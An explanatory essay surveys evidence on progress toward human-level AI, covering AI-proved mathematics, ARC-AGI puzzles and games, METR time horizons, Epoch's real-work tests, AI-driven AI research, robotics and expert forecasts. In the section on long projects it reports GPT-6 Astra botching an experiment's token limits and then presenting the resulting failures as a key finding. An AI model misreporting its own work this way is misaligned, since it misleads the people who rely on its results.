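This explanation is hard to believe for the best-known results of 2026. Experts had searched the literature on the Riemann hypothesis, 3SUM and spanning trees for decades, and a published solution would have been famous. A model that only repeated expert opinion would also not have refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. Aaronson said that OpenAI and Anthropic had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard logic puzzles are, and that this made him slightly less confident in the related conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

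Companies choose which results to announce, and outsiders don't know how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. One could therefore suspect that the famous problems AI solves are just those that happen to suit it, as the Robbins conjecture suited EQP. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this suspicion was reasonable until November. Yudkowsky considers the Riemann hypothesis different because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Naming a problem in advance prevents anyone from choosing it after the fact, but success on a single problem is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed on others.

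Language models have therefore passed the skeptics' test on any reasonable reading of it. The new proofs needed ideas that nothing in the theorems suggested, and at least one came from a general-purpose model with hardly any human guidance. The skeptics would have to accept that progress has been substantial. How much closer this brings human-level AI depends on how many other tasks the same methods can handle.

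### What automatic checking contributes

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which helps a model even after training. If a model gives a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, its owner can run it 1,000 times or more and keep any proof that an automatic checker accepts. A lawyer who gave sound advice that rarely would be useless, because someone competent would have to read all the bad advice to find the good. Most work is hard to check in the same way. A manager's decision or a history lesson has no definition of success that a computer could check in seconds, and it may be years before anyone knows how it turned out.

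On 25 November, in the same month as the Riemann proof, a Stanford physicist posted a paper, written with help from GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to give a quantum theory of gravity. The heads of OpenAI shared it. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied that the paper did not come close to giving one. He said it used an approach that had stalled in the 1980s, sidestepped a few of the known problems and assumed away or ignored the rest.

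OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also concerned physics, but the task was to prove an exact mathematical statement. Nobody has formally stated what a theory of quantum gravity must satisfy, so Lean could at most have checked the paper's equations. Oppenheim had to recognize from experience that the paper left out the hard part. This is only one paper, and physicists had published unsuccessful theories of quantum gravity long before AI. But GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that solved the spanning-tree problem, did not stop its user from making a claim that an expert could quickly reject.

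The models can prove some theorems without a checker. The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote sound proofs in prose, without Lean to reject their mistakes during the contest. In the 3SUM case, Anthropic formalized the main results only after the researchers had finished their paper. The models had learned to evaluate at least some arguments on their own. Nobody has established how well that ability carries over to subjects in which they could not practice against a checker.

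Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Researchers can measure the results of a new training method, such as the benchmark score of the model it produces, but testing it may take weeks on expensive computers, whereas Lean can check a short proof in seconds. AI research therefore allows far fewer attempts than mathematics, and a benchmark score is less reliable evidence of success than a checked proof.

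### Choosing problems and forming concepts

Mathematicians do more than prove statements that others have proposed. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. The Unique Games proof fits their description, since it settled the question but left a leading expert puzzled about why the answer is true. People can often gain understanding from such a proof later, though. Chan and his colleagues found a simpler 3SUM algorithm within weeks of the first. AI can help with this work too, as it did when Moshkovitz questioned Astra.

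People posed all the famous problems described here, some of them long ago. For example, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers have no great advantage at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson reports that an AI has proved the conjecture. Proving someone else's conjecture is no evidence that an AI can choose questions whose answers will matter, which is a separate skill.

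Some evidence suggests that models can usefully change the question. Claude was supposed to improve cryptographic constructions and instead found an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind them. Its zeta function result was also a by-product of another request. Colton's strict standard for earlier provers required a computer to both discover and prove a theorem that mathematicians consider important, and the 3SUM algorithm comes close to meeting it. But people had chosen the field and the starting point in both cases, and computer scientists had considered 3SUM important long before Claude worked on it.

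The evidence about new concepts is similarly mixed. According to Aaronson, Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games proof relies on a completely new code, a way of spreading out information to make errors detectable. She called it "alien craziness" but suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists. So the AI invented a mathematical object that worked in the proof. Concepts become valuable in mathematics when people use them to solve other problems, as they did with groups, and it is too early to tell whether anyone will use this code that way.

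In other cases, AI has worked with a human idea without replacing it. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One point on this curve is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), whose coordinates are also fractions, and drawing more lines like this gives infinitely many such points. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all of them this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

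*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which suggests that AI cannot readily invent better ones. But progress was rapid, since the record had risen only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. Human mathematicians also spend most of their time applying techniques that someone else invented. The searches show that AI can get much more out of a good human idea. Whether ranks have a limit is still an open question, and answering it probably requires a new idea.

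## Tests of breadth, and the abilities that remain hard

Mathematics is only one subject, and models can practice it far more easily than most subjects. To test whether a model can do more than it has practiced, researchers need tasks its developers could not have prepared it for.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

François Chollet's first ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, use small grids of colored cells. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the grids contain gray bars of different heights, and in every "after" grid the tallest bar has turned red and the shortest blue. Most people would color the right two bars in a new grid within seconds. The puzzles require no facts about the world, and remembering old answers doesn't help because each puzzle has its own rule. But *Watson & Holmes* (2026)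 points out that it is unclear how far success at such abstract tasks carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

A program can solve many of the simpler puzzles by brute force, generating a great many possible rules and keeping one that fits all the examples. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, makes this harder. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), its puzzles require several steps, each applied to the result of the one before. With 100 possible operations, there are 100 one-step rules but 100 million four-step rules.

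ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzles, runs a yearly contest in which programs have to work offline. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles this year, up from 24.03% in 2025. He also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), about a twentieth as many as GPT-2, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its makers trained it from scratch, so it did not start with a language model's general knowledge. A small and probably very narrow system can therefore solve about a third of the puzzles in a test of general reasoning. A score above 90% is harder to explain this way, but the small model shows that even this test can be partly solved by shortcuts.

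### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player sees only a grid and a set of possible actions. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Another has arms that extend, retract and rotate around a hub. Each game has several levels, and later ones add objects or rules to those the player has already worked out.

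About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and people could solve all of them. According to *VISTA* (2026), the score compares a model with first-time human players. A model gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish, loses credit if it needs more actions than people did, and gets more credit for later levels. If a game had five levels with weights from 1 to 5, a model that finished only the first three could score at most 6/15, or 40%.

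*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6, the best of those models, along with some later ones.

| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
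| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March scores probably understated the models' ability to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) included five games that imitated the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from the same generation as those that had scored below 1%, cleared every level of all five. The imitation was crude, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing the grid and reasoning about space.

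### One model, two scores

The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings turned on. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every model to keep the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both scores.

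With the standard harness, the model retains only its notes from one move to the next. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such limit, so the adapted score is the fairer comparison with humans. The standard score is still informative, since an agent on a long job also has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

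The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the software's role. The same two features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, so they can't account for a score of 99.9% without a much better model. They also contain no information about the games, unlike the chess knowledge that Deep Blue's builders gave it. But the features matter a lot once the model is good enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at its highest. A model can therefore seem to lack an ability it has because the software keeps discarding what the model needs to use it.

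ARC Prize tests these models on games that are not public, so a model can't memorize them. But a developer could write thousands of similar games and train a model on those. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that developers' training data had weakened earlier versions of the test, which is one reason the test changed to games. Outsiders can't tell how much of the jump from 1% to 100% came from such training.

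In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes his contest entry, an open Chinese model adapted to run on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder credits many separate improvements, such as compressing the model and keeping a record of each session, and found none decisive. This fits the view that AI advances by fixing one shortcoming after another, but most of his fixes improved the model's speed, memory and training in general rather than its play in particular games.

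The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Ten abilities and their average

In 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that covers ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%.

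GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but its scores were very uneven. It earned all ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, four for vision and none for storing long-term memories. A person with the same profile could pass many exams but would remember nothing from the day before, so the overall score would probably overstate their value to an employer.

An average treats abilities as interchangeable, so one more point for general knowledge counts as much as the first point for memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. That is too harsh, since GPT-5 was plainly useful. A milder penalty for uneven profiles gives it about 24%, according to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). How close GPT-5 was to the definition's well-educated adult therefore depends on how much strength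 in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

GPT-5 is also more than a year old. Given the ARC results, the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher on reasoning about new problems. The zero for long-term memory is harder to update, because agents now keep notes and files that partly substitute for it.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much work a model can do, which tests of reasoning or memory don't show. It defines the length of a task as the time a person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

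METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another four, it counts as a two-hour task. The model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

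Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks near its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely from task to task. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

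A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Adding unrelated parts to a task does not lengthen it, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

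METR's estimates of long horizons are uncertain because it has few long tasks, and for some of those it has to estimate how long a person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. The results had also become sensitive to how METR analyzed them. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The November update added tasks that take people far longer.

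The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks would then look harder for humans than the successful attempts suggest.

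Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the early growth in time horizons, which were well above 30 minutes by 2026.

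METR lists several reasons why a model with an eight-hour time horizon could not necessarily take over an eight-hour job. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, and models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result. METR compares models with a new hire or an outside contractor rather than someone who has known the project for years. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could manage a week of programming but only minutes of some other job.

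### Real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong and her co-authors graded the results as they would an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised everything they produced.

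A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in November, and again none of the six met the standard.

Epoch had dropped one task from the test because a model could already do it. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that leaves out tasks once models master them will always make models look unready, though Epoch dropped only one. Epoch is also small and does unusual work, and its staff designed and graded the test.

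The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article compares these figures with GPT-5's 57% on the ten abilities.

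Of the failed projects, 45.6% fell short of professional quality and another 35.7% were incomplete or had unusable files. The second problem may be easy to fix, since a model can learn to open a file and check that it works. The models in that first round were also far behind those of late 2026. The first-round results are good evidence that high scores on cognitive tests did not translate into paid work in 2025, but they are a poor estimate of what an agent could earn today.

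### AI doing AI research

Models have more practice at programming and AI research than at most other jobs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left everything else unchanged, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. METR found signs of a larger speed-up when it examined Anthropic in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, AI was probably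 also speeding up a lot of the work that people still led.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that the company had already reached it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the removed evidence.

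Google DeepMind gave a more modest account in October, reporting that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A change to which a human added one comment counts toward the 88% even if AI did nearly everything else, so that figure is not the opposite of Anthropic's 26%.

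AI can evidently do a substantial part of a demanding intellectual job. But both companies' figures are for models working alongside expert staff who choose the goals and catch mistakes, and neither has shown what its models would achieve without those staff.

### Difficulties that did not last

In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people found manageable. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring 95.8%. ARC Prize described the series as "easy for humans, hard for AI" in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and skeptics in 2025 cited ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that language models recite what they have learned and can't handle anything new.

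The same thing happened faster with the games. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* took AI's low scores on them as a sign that it lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence." In May, ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of error that kept both models below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Less than four months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard setup.

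In the adapted setup, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the typical person. ARC Prize had also expected models to need far more actions than people even when they won, which was reasonable because a program that tries things at random wastes most of its actions. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models tend either not to understand a game at all or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as people.

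Other forecasts were just as far off. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In January Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought her guess was much too conservative, and by November the longest time horizon was around 40 hours.

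The low scores accurately described the models at the time, but people were wrong to treat them as a sign that success was years away. A model that fails a test may need better vision, a way to keep notes or a few months of training, rather than a fundamental idea.

These difficult tasks all had definite scores, though, so developers knew exactly what to improve and could generate practice material. Most of the abilities that still look hard in December 2026 lack such a score.

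### Learning on the job

Employees usually learn from their mistakes at work, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model therefore does not retain what it learned in one task unless software saves a record and supplies it the next time. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories reflects this limitation.

Notes can make up for some of it. While playing, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects in each game and how they affected each other. When it could run code, it also wrote small programs for particular games. For the maze, it first built a route finder, then added rules for combat and patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. Frieder's agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed, the guesses they had ruled out and scripts worth reusing. This is learning from experience, even though the parameters don't change.

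It is less clear that notes are enough for a job that lasts years. Notes can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but they can't easily record how an experienced editor senses that a paragraph is too long. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its own graphics, and the model still produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer drew a simple one. The model apparently did not pick up what the examples had in common.

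Developers could also retrain a model on the records of a particular job. Because retraining changes the model's parameters, it can teach things that nobody has written down, but it takes many examples and can make the model worse at something else. A convincing test would put a model and a new hire in the same job for several months and see whose work improved more. Frieder's system had nine hours for its games, which was enough to show that a model can learn rules within a session, but not that it can keep improving at a profession.

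### Reliability over long projects

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to an employer who can't tell its successes from its failures. If the curve in the example had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Its actual 99% horizon could be longer or shorter. METR does not report one because measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

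The same curve also gives grounds for optimism. METR found that the horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. If METR is right, a horizon of 24 minutes at 99% would grow to about four hours within a year.

Models can already carry out very long projects under favorable conditions. Claude wrote 16 million tokens without human input while working toward the 3SUM algorithm, and the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Errors don't accumulate in long computations like these if something catches them as they occur, as Lean does. Nothing caught them in one of Epoch's tasks, where GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

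A careful researcher would have been suspicious of so many empty runs. Astra surely knew enough to diagnose the problem if someone had pointed it out. Its ability to manage a long project therefore depends partly on having the judgment to notice when a result looks wrong.

### Judgment without an answer key

METR's November update included tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data.

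We would expect these results if models owe much of their skill at mathematics to automatic checking, since nobody can rate a million research plans. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated, but its evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics, and it cautioned that the same acceleration may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted this pattern on the day Astra came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model impressive, but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. The tests by Epoch and METR that autumn supported his prediction.

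But the evidence has weaknesses. METR's researchers are among the world's most experienced designers of AI tests, and many competent people would also fail to propose a test those researchers found useful. The right rating for a philosophical argument is a matter of opinion, so a model may lose points for disagreeing with the people who set the standard. These objections don't apply well to Epoch's cluttered chart or Astra's empty runs, which look like plain mistakes.

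Models also do well at some work that requires taste. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, asked Fable 5.2 to surprise the readers of his newsletter. It made a video with a twist ending from that single request, without feedback. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he writes that the video showed creativity and judgment and was about as good as a human expert's. He calls the model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs as a whole. He writes that its weaknesses are now harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

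Models show judgment in some tasks and not in others, so it is probably not a single ability that they lack. Testers can't easily predict which tasks those will be, which makes it risky to leave a model unsupervised even if its average work is good.

### Physical skill

Human-level AI requires a robot only if the definition includes physical work as well as intellectual work. AI still looks furthest from human level in physical work, since startups have only begun testing humanoid robots in homes.

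A home is a difficult place to work even for a robot with good hands. Every kitchen has different drawers, and a robot may have to find a cup behind a cereal box or handle a wet plate. It also can't undo breaking a glass the way a software agent can restore an earlier version of a file. If clearing a table takes 20 actions and the robot performs each correctly 95% of the time, it finishes without an error only 36% of the time.

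Developers also have much less data for training robots. The internet is full of text and video, but video does not record how hard a hand squeezed or which signals moved its muscles. Companies have to collect such data by having people steer robots, or produce it in simulations. Simulations only approximate friction and soft materials, so a robot that has practiced folding a simulated shirt a million times can still fail with a real one.

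There is evidence, however, that robots can cope with unfamiliar homes, as a general household robot would have to. In April 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. They put dishes in the sink and made beds, though not always successfully. After training in about 100 places, the system did nearly as well in a new one as a version that had trained there.

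These were short chores chosen by the company, and they don't show that a robot could run a household for a week without help. They are also too old to show what the best robots can do in December 2026. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to solved in eight months, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a game at once, while a robot has to practice in real time and needs someone to put the dishes back between attempts.

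## Surveys, forecasts and market prices

Tests measure what machines can do now, so estimating when human-level AI will arrive also requires a guess about future progress. Surveys collect such guesses from people who know the field. Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction shows that even pioneers can be badly wrong. Averaging many experts' forecasts cancels some of their individual errors, but not the errors they share.

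In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents when machines would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The table shows the median year for a 50% chance.

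| Group | Replies | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |

For the whole sample, the median was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

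*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI. The largest group came from conferences on building general intelligence, then a small specialty, and gave the earliest date. Without that group, the overall median would have been about 2050, so the choice of whom to invite moved the median by roughly a decade.

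Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets. Language models, which have since come closest to human-level AI, are neural networks trained on very large datasets, so only a minority of the experts picked each part of that method. People who don't know which method will work have little basis for estimating when human-level AI will arrive.

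### All tasks and all occupations

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran larger surveys with a more demanding definition. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. In 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, offered them $50 each and got 2,778 replies (15%).

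Most respondents were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". These are the dates by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years in 2023 and by 104 years in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests possible reasons for the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon, and name another that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. They may also have thought of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. And only the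 question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. None of these reasons seems enough to justify a gap of about 70 years.

Even two logically equivalent questions got different answers. In 2023, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Answers also varied with respondents' backgrounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do all tasks in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America.

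The forecasts also changed in response to new systems. The date for all tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Researchers who had expected such systems would have had no reason to change their forecasts, so most evidently had not expected them.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet. But the surveys also asked about particular tasks, and machines have since done some of them.

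| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | – |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | – |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | – | 2050 |

The full wording of the third milestone is stricter than the table suggests. A machine has to prove the theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with them. The hundreds of results that AI companies released in 2026 meet the proving requirement, about 19 years before the date forecast in the 2023 survey. It is less clear that AI can choose theorems worth proving, because people posed most of the problems.

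The last milestone requires a solution without further human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly qualify, because Alpöge guided Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which an internal model produced, probably comes closer. Even on a strict reading, AI nearly reached this milestone 24 years ahead of the forecast.

More recent forecasters were also surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of scientists, economists and other specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within about a year, a period to which the forecast would give about a 6% chance if the chance were the same each year for 15 years.

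In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, 172 questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). With so many questions, even a good forecaster should expect a few unlikely events to happen. But all of these forecasts about mathematics underestimated AI.

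Researchers seem to have expected mathematics to be among the last things machines learned. In both surveys, the forecast date for publishable theorems was only two years before the date for all tasks (2059 and 2061 in the first, 2045 and 2047 in the second). If that order is right, the proofs of 2026 mean that human-level AI is very near.

In 2016 researchers expected machines to fold laundry 37 years before doing research mathematics, and in 2023 they still thought laundry was some years away. This suggests that they had underestimated how hard laundry is for machines. They had apparently judged by how hard it is for people, though according to Moravec's paradox tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines.

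Some famous predictions, by contrast, expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed. These included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The only success was a forecast of the Olympiad gold medal. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and people who make bold public predictions are not typical experts.

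Another of the four failures was less serious than it looks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. This came true about a year late at Anthropic, which reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

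Assuming that human-level AI happens, the experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 (the headline date) and 75% by 2065. They also gave a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying each figure by 80% to include this, their answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

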